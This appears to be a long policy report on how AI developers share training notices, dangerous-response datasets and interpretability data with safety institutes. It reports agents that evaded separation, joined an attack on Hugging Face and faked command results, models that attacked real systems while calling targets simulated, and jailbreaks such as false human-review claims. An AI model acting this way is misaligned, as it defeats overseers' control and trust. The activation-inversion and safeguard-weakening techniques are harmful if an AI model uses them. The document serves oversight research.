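| Compute and dates | About 50,000 chips at 40% use |
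| Compute and chips | A run of about 28 days, and so an earliest release date if the start is known |

The run takes about 33 million chip-hours, so a competitor that assumes a price of $2 an hour would estimate its cost at about $67 million. Some pairs of figures reveal less. Tokens and dates, for example, show only how fast the run processes its data. The public version above avoids exact figures for this reason. It uses "more than 10²⁵" and "this summer", which are true but too imprecise to use in the formula.

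### The European duty

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

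The second trigger makes the deadline earlier. The sample run would pass 10²⁵ operations on its sixth day, but the developer would know long before then that it would. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that large runs take "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". If the developer settled its plan on 20 April, it would have to notify by 4 May, four weeks before training began.

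The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives two ways of estimating compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware. The sample notice used the architecture-based method for its compute and the hardware-based method for its dates. The guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

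The European notice gives institutes limited information for planning. Under Article 52, the developer must supply the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes this as including the estimated compute and the method of calculation, which covers one of Belfield's eight items. The developer can also argue that its model, exceptionally, is not a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk if it discovers the model in some other way. The article does not require the Commission to tell institutes outside the EU, so UK AISI would need its own arrangement with the developer.

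### The American duty, now revoked

For fifteen months, the United States had a reporting duty that applied earlier in planning. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to make companies report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training models with serious security risks. Until the department set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power, which could have given officials a separate check on developers' figures.

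The US Department of Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies email it each quarter about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they planned in the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer in confidence. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

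Neither version would have covered the sample run. Its compute is a little under half of 10²⁶ operations, and the cluster's top speed of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second is half the threshold for clusters. Even a run above the threshold could have finished before the next quarterly report was due. If a developer decided on 20 April to start a four-week run on 1 June, its next report would be due on 15 July, about two weeks after training had finished.

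The AGORA database of AI laws and policies still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule.

His own Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, concerns the release of models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks companies to volunteer new models for up to 30 days of government examination before other trusted partners receive them. Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified test of its hacking ability, so the government needs a working model before it can apply the order. The Research Service also mentions bills on testing and transparency, but they were still proposals in July 2026.

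State law comes a little closer to requiring notice. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) explain that California's SB 53 applies to a developer once it has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Starting a run can therefore bring a company under the law, but they describe no duty to announce it. The company must report serious incidents and, if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. They describe New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as similar. An American institute that wants notice before training therefore has to get it by agreement.

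Companies' published promises do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for vague wording such as "may" and "aim to". Under that framework, the company aims to inform governments if it finds that a model has reached a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public. By then the company already has a model to assess, and the institute may have lost weeks it could have spent preparing.

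### Where a notice can fail

A threshold based on compute works best when nearly all the training happens in pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, said this stage accounted for the vast majority of the compute. But developers can also use a lot of compute afterwards on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns to repeat what worked.

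Suppose the developer in the example adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning in the autumn, bringing the model's total to 1.08 × 10²⁶. The model would have crossed the threshold in Biden's order, which counted the compute used to train it. The Commerce proposal counted compute per "training run". Its definition of training included reinforcement learning but left unclear whether two stages several months apart were one run or two. If they were two, the developer would never have had to report. The European threshold is cumulative, which avoids this problem, but the model already passed it in June, and Article 52 does not require a second notice. An agreement between an institute and a developer could fix both problems by counting all training on the same model and requiring an update before each major stage.

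The end of training is also a poor guide to when the risk begins. A company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it to customers, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that outsiders have little oversight of such use. The paper proposes that companies disclose the model's capabilities, what they use it for, its safety measures and who governs it. A training notice could at least give the date internal use will start. If the sample developer plans to start using its model internally on 30 June, four weeks of testing that begin the same day will finish too late to inform the decision to start.

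Compute is only a rough guide to capability, as the European Commission accepts. A better training method could produce a more dangerous model from a run below the threshold. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* recommends that developers share early signs of dangerous abilities as soon as they identify them. An institute would benefit from receiving these reports as well as notices based on compute. The reports would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, but they give less warning because someone has to find the ability first.

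End dates also slip. If the sample cluster ran at 30% of its top speed instead of 40%, the run would take 37 days and the institute's testers would wait nine days for a model. Faulty hardware or a restart could delay it further. The notice should give a range of end dates, and the developer should report any change of more than a few days when it happens, because quarterly reports are far too slow.

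A notice that is accurate but too vague to be useful is harder to fix. For example, "We may begin a significant training run in the second half of the year, and we expect improved performance" could be true. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the record of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to point out that companies often control how others learn about the risks of their models, and may have reasons to conceal or distort those risks. A government can ask for predictions specific enough to turn out wrong, such as a range of scores on a named test, and compare them with the results after training. Belfield suggests a similar comparison for testing plans, to check whether outside evaluators got the time and resources the company promised. One missed forecast proves little, because even an honest developer can't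 predict a model's abilities exactly, but a developer should explain a series of misses in the same direction.

### Is it too much work?

Belfield argues that notices would add little work for developers, who may object to the burden, because they already have the information. They cannot book tens of thousands of chips without knowing when, where and how they will use them, and writing this down would be a small fraction of the cost of the run.

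The American proposal offers a rough check, since the Federal Register puts the work at 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected. That comes to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or eight weeks of work for one person, and 1,000 hours each for five, or about half a year's work. The agency that wanted the rule made this estimate, so the true figure might well be higher. Even at several times the estimate, the paperwork would be a minor expense for a company planning a run like the one above.

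Belfield's reply is weaker on the forecasts. He assumes that companies have predicted their models' capabilities because they promised to assess risks, but the promise was voluntary, and a private guess is easier to make than one that officials will check. Lawyers may want to approve every number. The company also risks a leak, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. A short notice reduces both problems, which is a reason to ask first for the dates, the compute and the expected capability, and to request more only when the answers raise questions.

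Some companies will also worry that a notice requirement will lead to stricter ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents advance notice as a first step. As models become more capable, regulators could also require a risk assessment before training, and eventually their approval. *Certified Safe* shows that an approval system might demand much more, including a full specification of the model's architecture and training data. Developers who expect this may resist giving notice, even if the first form takes only an afternoon to complete.

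## Preparing a dataset of dangerous model responses

A dangerous-response dataset may contain thousands of transcripts, and most of the work of preparing one goes into recording how each response was produced. An engineer can learn little from a harmful answer alone, because the same model may refuse a request once and answer it later. Someone may have changed a setting in between, or the response may have varied because the model generates text partly at random.

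### What a record contains

This invented record describes its contents where a real one would hold the full text.

| Field | Invented entry | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for help attacking a factory's control system, with the jailbreak and all earlier turns | To run the same test |
| Response | The full answer, plus the refusals from failed attempts | To judge how harmful the answer is |
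| Model version | Snapshot of 3 March, randomness setting, 9 successes in 20 attempts | To tell a real repair from a lucky refusal |
| Safeguard settings | Refusal training on, prompt classifier on, response classifier off | To find the layer that failed |
| Grader's judgement | "Usable with some skill", from one expert and one automatic grader, with the marking guide | To compare the result with its own standard |
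| Harm category | Hacking, no legitimate use | To send the record to the right specialist |
| Origin | Prompt by a tester, jailbreak from an automated search, no customer data | To know which privacy and legal checks apply |

The number of attempts is easy to leave out. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so an engineer who saw it fail once after a repair would have learned very little. If the repair had no effect, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

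People probably argue most about the grader's judgement, because "harmful" can mean either that the model gave working instructions or that it discussed a nasty subject. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test for models that look up documents before answering, counts a response only if it conveys the specific thing or procedure in the expected answer. It also separates refusals because a request is dangerous, which show a working safeguard, from refusals where the model says its documents don't cover the subject. A model that refuses for the second reason may answer once it has better documents. People checked the automatic refusal labels on 100 examples.

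A record should also include who or what did the grading. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests how AI agents behave in simulated crimes, checked its automatic harm classifier on 1,198 steps that Claude Opus 5 had labelled. The classifier found 95.2% of the harmful runs, and 94.3% of the runs it flagged were harmful. But people read only the 390 steps that the classifier had flagged, so the 95.2% figure depends on Claude having labelled the other 808 correctly.

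Harm categories need definitions because organisations classify harms differently. The written rules behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a publicly available safeguard classifier, list 18 kinds of harmful request, from making chemical weapons to fraud. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses five: biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. A request about explosives would come under conventional weapons in *ClearHarm* but could come under terrorism or physical violence in *HaloGuard 1.0*. Two institutes that merged their datasets by label alone would get misleading totals.

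### What the records are for

An engineer who wants to reproduce a flaw usually needs a few complete records rather than a large collection. UK AISI sent OpenAI about a dozen reports in 2025. They were useful even though the company's other testing of its biological safeguards ran to more than 5,000 hours, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and allowed harmful content to enter or leave without triggering moderation. To reproduce a flaw like that, the engineer needs to know which product and settings the tester used, as well as the prompt and response.

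In September 2025, Anthropic described its exchanges with CAISI and UK AISI. Testers got past early versions of its classifiers in several ways, including by falsely claiming in a prompt that human review had already taken place, a weakness Anthropic then patched. When testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. To choose between patching and restructuring, a developer needs enough detail to see why an attack worked.

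Anthropic also sent the institutes records of known vulnerabilities, a description of how its safeguards fit together, lists of specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. UK AISI confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and safeguard details. CyberScoop reported that they had shared training data too, but neither company's post mentions this or gives the number or format of the prompts or transcripts exchanged. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reports that the renamed CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so the American side may become harder to follow.

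Training a safeguard classifier takes many examples, including harmless ones, so an institute's most alarming transcripts are not enough on their own. If every training example that mentions uranium is dangerous, the classifier may learn to flag physics homework.

A shared dataset can also show whether two graders apply the same standard. Suppose an institute and a developer each grade the same 100 responses. Both call 20 harmful and 70 harmless. They disagree about the other 10, and each side calls five of those harmful. They agree 90% of the time, but some of that agreement is luck, because both call most responses harmless. Each side labels 25% of responses harmful, so chance alone would make them agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

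(0.90 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the developer supplies its marking guide, the institute can do much of this comparison itself by applying both guides to the 100 responses, then send only the 10 on which the results differ.

### Agent transcripts and written reasoning

An agent can do harm by running commands or contacting people, even if it never writes a harmful answer. Its record therefore needs to include the task it received, the tools and network access it had, and every action with its time and result. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

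The best public account of sharing records of dangerous model responses concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test and meant to keep them separate. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Neither is a government body, but a safety institute investigating a similar incident would need much the same material.

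METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, describes three visits to OpenAI's premises totaling six days.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the reviewers could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message, and that most of the attack was missing from the set |
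| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The order of events, and that agents had falsified parts of the record |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The reviewers tested this set by taking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the reviewers could trace only three of these. OpenAI found six of the 15, and after a larger check estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the message board. The reviewers then traced 93 out of 100 messages to the exact action and found the likely writer of six more.

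A recipient can use this check whenever a sender holds two records of the same events. The gap in the first set would have been hard to notice from that set alone. The extra transcripts also changed the findings, because the reviewers learned only from them that agents had successfully faked the results of some commands. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The fakes they found were all small and obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. A sender should therefore use logs from a system that the agents cannot reach, and say so in the record.

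The transcripts had no times for individual actions either. The reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent checked a clock, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions to check the estimates. In a larger test of their own, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI could have spared the reviewers this work by logging the time of each action as the agents ran.

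The written reasoning was important because the same break-in could have several motives. The reviewers concluded from it that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers, and recognised that the attack was outside their task. A model's reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour, so the reviewers' account of motive is less certain than their account of the actions.

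OpenAI let the reviewers read the reasoning in full but restricted what they could publish. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The reviewers paraphrased others, but left one out because they weren't sure what it meant and a paraphrase would have looked too precise. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's own report has essentially no verbatim reasoning, so outsiders depend heavily on those 30 passages.

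OpenAI and the reviewers also agreed to limit the review to seven questions, which excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs would be enough. The reviewers couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. There was far too much text to read, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers spent about $400,000 in free computing credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, even though that model was behind the other 5% of the agents. METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and that METR could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. More transcripts would only help a recipient that can analyse them reliably.

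A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the investigation to be as independent as a transport accident investigation. The terms were narrow, but they let METR state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without explanation, and METR said OpenAI had not. The reviewers took no payment, but they admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

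The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since gone further and wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. American guidance from October 2026 is more modest. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including notifying the government. A notification would alert an institute to an incident, but the institute would still have to negotiate for the transcripts.

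### How a dataset can cause harm

The most direct danger is that somebody follows the instructions in the responses. Careful labels make this worse, because someone who steals the dataset can sort the records by score and read only the answers that experts judged most usable. If the dataset includes jailbreaks that haven't been fixed, the thief can use those too.

A thief could also use the dataset to train a model. Training a publicly available model on pairs of harmful requests and helpful answers can make it stop refusing. Training on a narrow set of harmful answers can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Long passages of written reasoning have commercial value too, because a competitor can train its own model to imitate them and copy some of the original model's ability without paying to develop it.

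Dangerous responses can end up in training data without anyone stealing them. A developer may collect a leaked transcript along with other public web pages, and a later model could learn both the dangerous content and the test questions. A later agent trained on transcripts like those from the Hugging Face attack might also learn how to mislead a scoring system.

Supporting files can be dangerous too. *VirtualCrime* gives only sample keywords from its harm classifier because the complete lists describe means of killing and destruction in operational detail.

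### Making the material less sensitive

**Redaction** works well when the recipient needs only part of a record, as a developer repairing a jailbreak usually does. But if the quantities are removed from a set of instructions, an expert can't judge whether the instructions would work. Redaction can also hide how someone reached a conclusion. OpenAI removed the method behind one of METR's estimates of missing activity, so readers can't check that figure.

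**Proxy questions** replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. For example, a tester might ask a model to plan the production of an ordinary protein and use the result to judge its ability to help produce a toxin. This inference requires separate evidence that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one. Proxy questions also can't test safeguards, because safeguards should let harmless questions through.

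Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a related problem with ambiguous questions. One question in an older test asks for a program that posts hate speech automatically. Without the word "hate", it becomes an ordinary programming request, but the answer is nearly as useful to the attacker. A jailbreak that merely rewords the question then looks more powerful than it is. The researchers' own 179 prompts ask only for things with no legitimate use, which makes them a better test of jailbreaks. But they don't test how a model handles borderline requests, which real users are more likely to send.

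FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of those borderline cases. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the American institute, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Models often rated the severity of a question differently from experts. Even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous, they usually answered it.

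**Scores without the questions or responses** reveal very little to a thief. Scale AI could report that the best models got about 67% on DualChem without releasing any of the questions. But a developer that wants to change how its model handles risky questions would need to see some of them.

**Synthetic examples** are prompts or conversations that someone writes, or has a model write, in place of real ones. **Lists of warning signs** describe what a dangerous conversation looks like without including one. In the most detailed public case, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) used both to develop a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The NNSA, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, could not share classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand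 over users' conversations.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how Anthropic and the NNSA avoided both. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of signs that separate weapons work from discussion of energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and generated a test set from the NNSA's example prompts. The NNSA checked the classifier's results against the correct labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. The test used more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

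The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 316 prompts, for example, 231 would be harmful and the classifier would have missed 12 of them. With a test of that size, the true miss rate on similar prompts could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. There would also be only 85 harmless prompts, so a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have a fair chance of flagging none of them.

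Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. In another trial, Anthropic's testers sent dangerous prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. The company gives no detection rate for real traffic, where nobody knows the right label in advance. The method is still worth copying, because it let the two sides build a working classifier without exchanging their most sensitive material. But synthetic tests are tidier than real use, so an institute should expect a classifier to perform worse after release.

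**Held-back portions** are records that the sender keeps to test later whether a repair also works on unseen questions. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a new American testing programme based on the same principle, in which developers volunteer their models and NIST tests them on unseen data. Holding records back leaves the developer with less to learn from.

**Marker strings** are long random sequences of characters that the sender puts in every file. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the dataset. Giving each recipient a different string can also help the sender identify whose copy leaked. Markers take almost no effort to add, but they rely on developers to search for them, and the search will miss any record copied without its marker.

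### How many records to share

A little statistics shows how large a test set has to be. Suppose an institute sends 300 dangerous prompts through a safeguard classifier and it catches them all. If the classifier's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

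(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A classifier with a miss rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives the approximate miss rate at which the chance of passing is 5%.

| Independent prompts, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 179 (the size of ClearHarm) | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

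One miss in 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many prompts, which is expensive if experts have to write them.

The prompts must also be independent. If a tester writes 10 questions and rewords each one 30 times, the classifier may catch or miss all 30 versions of each question. The 300 prompts would then provide little more evidence than 10, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%. Synthetic sets are especially prone to this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues had one model propose their categories and prompts in a single conversation, so the 179 prompts may well be more alike than requests from 179 different people would be.

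The calculation estimates how often a classifier misses ordinary dangerous requests of the kinds in the test set. Even with 3,000 independent prompts, it is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed, because an attacker does not choose prompts at random and can keep trying until one works, then reuse it. Finding the best attack takes skilled testers, like those who worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

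A large test doesn't require sharing a large amount of material. An institute that can run the classifier itself can test it on 3,000 prompts, then send the developer the number of misses and complete records of the failures that need repair. If the developer doubts the grading, the institute can finalize the list of records and then let the developer choose 60 at random to check. If all 60 are correctly graded, the overall error rate is probably below 5%, and the check has required sharing only 2% of the material.

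## Preparing interpretability data

A transcript shows what a model wrote and did, but an institute may also need to know why. UK AISI tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage. However, the models could reliably tell the tests from ordinary work when researchers asked them to, so they may have behaved well only because they recognised a test, which a transcript might not reveal.

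To measure recognition, the researchers showed a model one record and asked whether it came from a test, or showed it two and asked which looked more like a test. This shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it did so during the run, which interpretability data might show.

### The main kinds of data

A language model produces one activation, a list of numbers, for each token at each layer. A large model might have 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning each list has 8,192 numbers. A single number rarely means much, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

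A probe is a small detector for one such pattern. To build one for test recognition, a researcher collects activations from runs in which the model recognised a test and runs in which it didn't, then trains the probe to separate them. The simplest kind multiplies each number *x* in the activation by a learned weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂x₈₁₉₂ + b

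A probe score above a chosen threshold counts as recognition of a test. The probe could then flag a run in which the model never mentioned a test. Labelling the training runs is the hard part, because researchers often have only the model's own words as evidence of which runs involved recognition.

A sparse autoencoder is more useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

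activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature and each *f* is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. Suppose a model claims not to know how to make a toxin. Strong features for production steps that the question left out would be a better sign that the model was concealing knowledge than a strong feature for the toxin itself, which would prove little because the question mentioned the toxin.

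A steering vector changes a model's behaviour. Researchers can make one by subtracting the average activation in ordinary runs from the average in test runs. They then add some multiple of it to the activations while the model works:

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

Steering with a negative strength may make the model less likely to treat its situation as a test. If it then sabotages work it had previously left alone, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Steering can also damage a model's other abilities, so the institute should check that random vectors of the same size don't have the same effect.

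A circuit diagram shows how features influence one another between the prompt and the answer. A diagram of a refusal might show whether the model responded to the danger of the request or only to a particular word, which an attacker could easily replace. Researchers check a link by switching off one feature and measuring the change in the next. A diagram usually covers only one prompt, so it is weak evidence about how the model handles others.

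### Size and labelling

Raw activations take up far more space than text. With one list per layer and 2 bytes per number:

8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

The activations for a million tokens therefore take up about 1.3 TB, while the text takes up about 4 MB. Storage becomes a serious problem with agent transcripts. METR worked with about 1,300 of them after the Hugging Face attack, and even at an average of one million tokens each, their activations would fill about 1,700 TB. Researchers sometimes record several lists at each layer, which would multiply the total.

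An institute rarely needs everything, and a narrower request cuts the size dramatically:

| Material from a million tokens | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| All 80 layers | 1.3 TB |
| One layer | 16 GB |
| 100 active features per token at one layer, at 6 bytes each | 0.6 GB |
| One layer, only the last token of each 1,000-token passage | 16 MB |
| One simple probe or steering vector | 16 KB |

Each activation file needs a label with the exact model version, the layer and the point within it, the number format, and the tokens the activations belong to. Without these details, the recipient can't interpret the numbers. A probe also needs the model version, because further training can shift the patterns it detects. If the developer keeps the model version and the full transcript, it can recompute the activations later, so it doesn't have to store terabytes of them in case somebody asks.

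### What the data gives away

Activations can reveal the text that produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts will almost surely produce different activations at the last token, under standard assumptions about how developers set up and train a model. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model they tested.

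The SIPIT algorithm uses this fact to recover a prompt one token at a time. The activation at each position depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so an attacker can run the same model on possible first tokens until one produces the right activation, keep that token, and repeat this for each later token. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has about 50,000 possible tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, compared with 50,000²⁰ for testing every possible 20-token prompt.

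SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it calculates which tokens are most promising and tries those first. It recovered all 100 test prompts from the smallest version of GPT-2, taking 28 seconds on average, whereas trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. It also perfectly recovered ten-token prompts from compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

SIPIT needs the model's weights and the activations of every token at one layer. In principle, the last token's activation is enough to identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this to future work. SIPIT still works when the activations contain errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

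Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different method on GPT-2's last layer. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they let the program consider more candidates for each token. The prompts were short and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly an attacker could decode a long agent transcript from a leading model.

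An institute that receives activations from a closed model can't use SIPIT because it doesn't have the weights. But *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker in much the same position, an outside safety auditor who secretly keeps the activations. The auditor runs its own prompts through the model, collects the resulting activations, and trains a second program to translate activations back into text.

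This attack scored 81.6 out of 100 for matching the original tokens, on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. An attack that used the weights scored 86.88 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, using only a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The translation gets worse if the auditor's own prompts don't resemble the hidden ones.

Dong and colleagues tried four defences: storing numbers less precisely, randomly deleting some, and two ways of adding noise. None prevented recovery completely. The defences could block the attack that doesn't use the model's weights only by making the model much less useful.

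Removing the text from a file of activations therefore does little to keep the conversations private. A developer might send some activations with their text and others without it, not realising that the recipient could use the first set to learn to decode the rest. If some conversations must stay private, the developer should leave out their activations too.

Institutes also risk exposing their secret questions, because a developer has its own model's weights and could use them to recover the questions from stored activations. An institute that asks a developer not to log its tests should make sure the request covers activations and the cached calculations that speed up long conversations.

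Activations also reveal facts about the model. Anyone who receives 80 lists of 8,192 numbers for each token knows how many layers the model has and how wide it is. For a model of the standard design, a common rule of thumb then gives its approximate size:

12 × layers × width² = 12 × 80 × 8,192² ≈ 64 billion parameters

The estimate would be far too low for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. A developer can hide the number of layers by sending activations from only one layer, but it would have to transform the data to hide the width.

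A recipient can sometimes recover some of a model's parameters from shared activations and scores. At its final step, a language model multiplies the last layer's activation by a large table of parameters to get a score for every possible next token. If each activation has 8,192 numbers and there are 128,000 possible tokens, the table contains about a billion parameters. Someone with 8,192 sufficiently different activations from this point, and all the scores for each, could solve for the table, but the rest of the model would remain unknown.

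In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues essentially recovered this table for two older OpenAI models without seeing any activations, using less than $20 of ordinary queries. Their attack relied on detailed information about token scores, and OpenAI changed its service in response. A developer that shares final-layer activations should therefore withhold the full scores unless the institute needs them.

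Probes, features and steering vectors can also help someone who controls a model weaken its safeguards, because a pattern linked to refusal shows where in the model to interfere.

### Four ways to share

A developer can give an institute its findings, a trained probe, the results of running the institute's own code, or raw activations. The table lists these from least to most revealing.

| What the institute receives | How it can check | How selective reporting could mislead it |
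|---|---|---|
| The developer's findings | Ask for comparison groups and a list of every analysis | The developer omits analyses that came out badly |
| A trained probe and its test scores | Have the developer run the probe on new examples that the institute has labelled | The developer reports the best of many probes |
| Results from the institute's code, run on the developer's system | Include prompts whose results it already knows | The developer uses another model version or excludes some runs |
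| Raw activations | Choose runs at random and have some recomputed | The developer leaves out awkward runs |

Anthropic published findings of this kind in September 2026, after its models had attacked real systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. It analysed one of these models, an unreleased research model, with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary English. In 225 of 300 answers to a follow-up question, the model had indicated it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of these it carried on anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated. On this and other questions, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was sometimes making excuses. Anthropic found a stable sign of this in 10 of the 210 answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its target was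 real and stopped.

How much this comparison proves depends on the number of answers in the second group. If it were only the 15 left over from the 225, Anthropic would have had a good chance of finding nothing even if excuses were just as common there:

(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48, or 48%

An institute should also ask when the developer chose its definitions, because a developer that tried several could report whichever it preferred. For example, Anthropic called a sign stable if at least three of five NLA attempts each marked ten or more tokens in the answer. A different rule would have given a different count.

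Interviews can uncover analyses that a developer left out. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gives METR access to additional transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's description doesn't mention activations, but METR could ask employees which interpretability results they decided not to publish.

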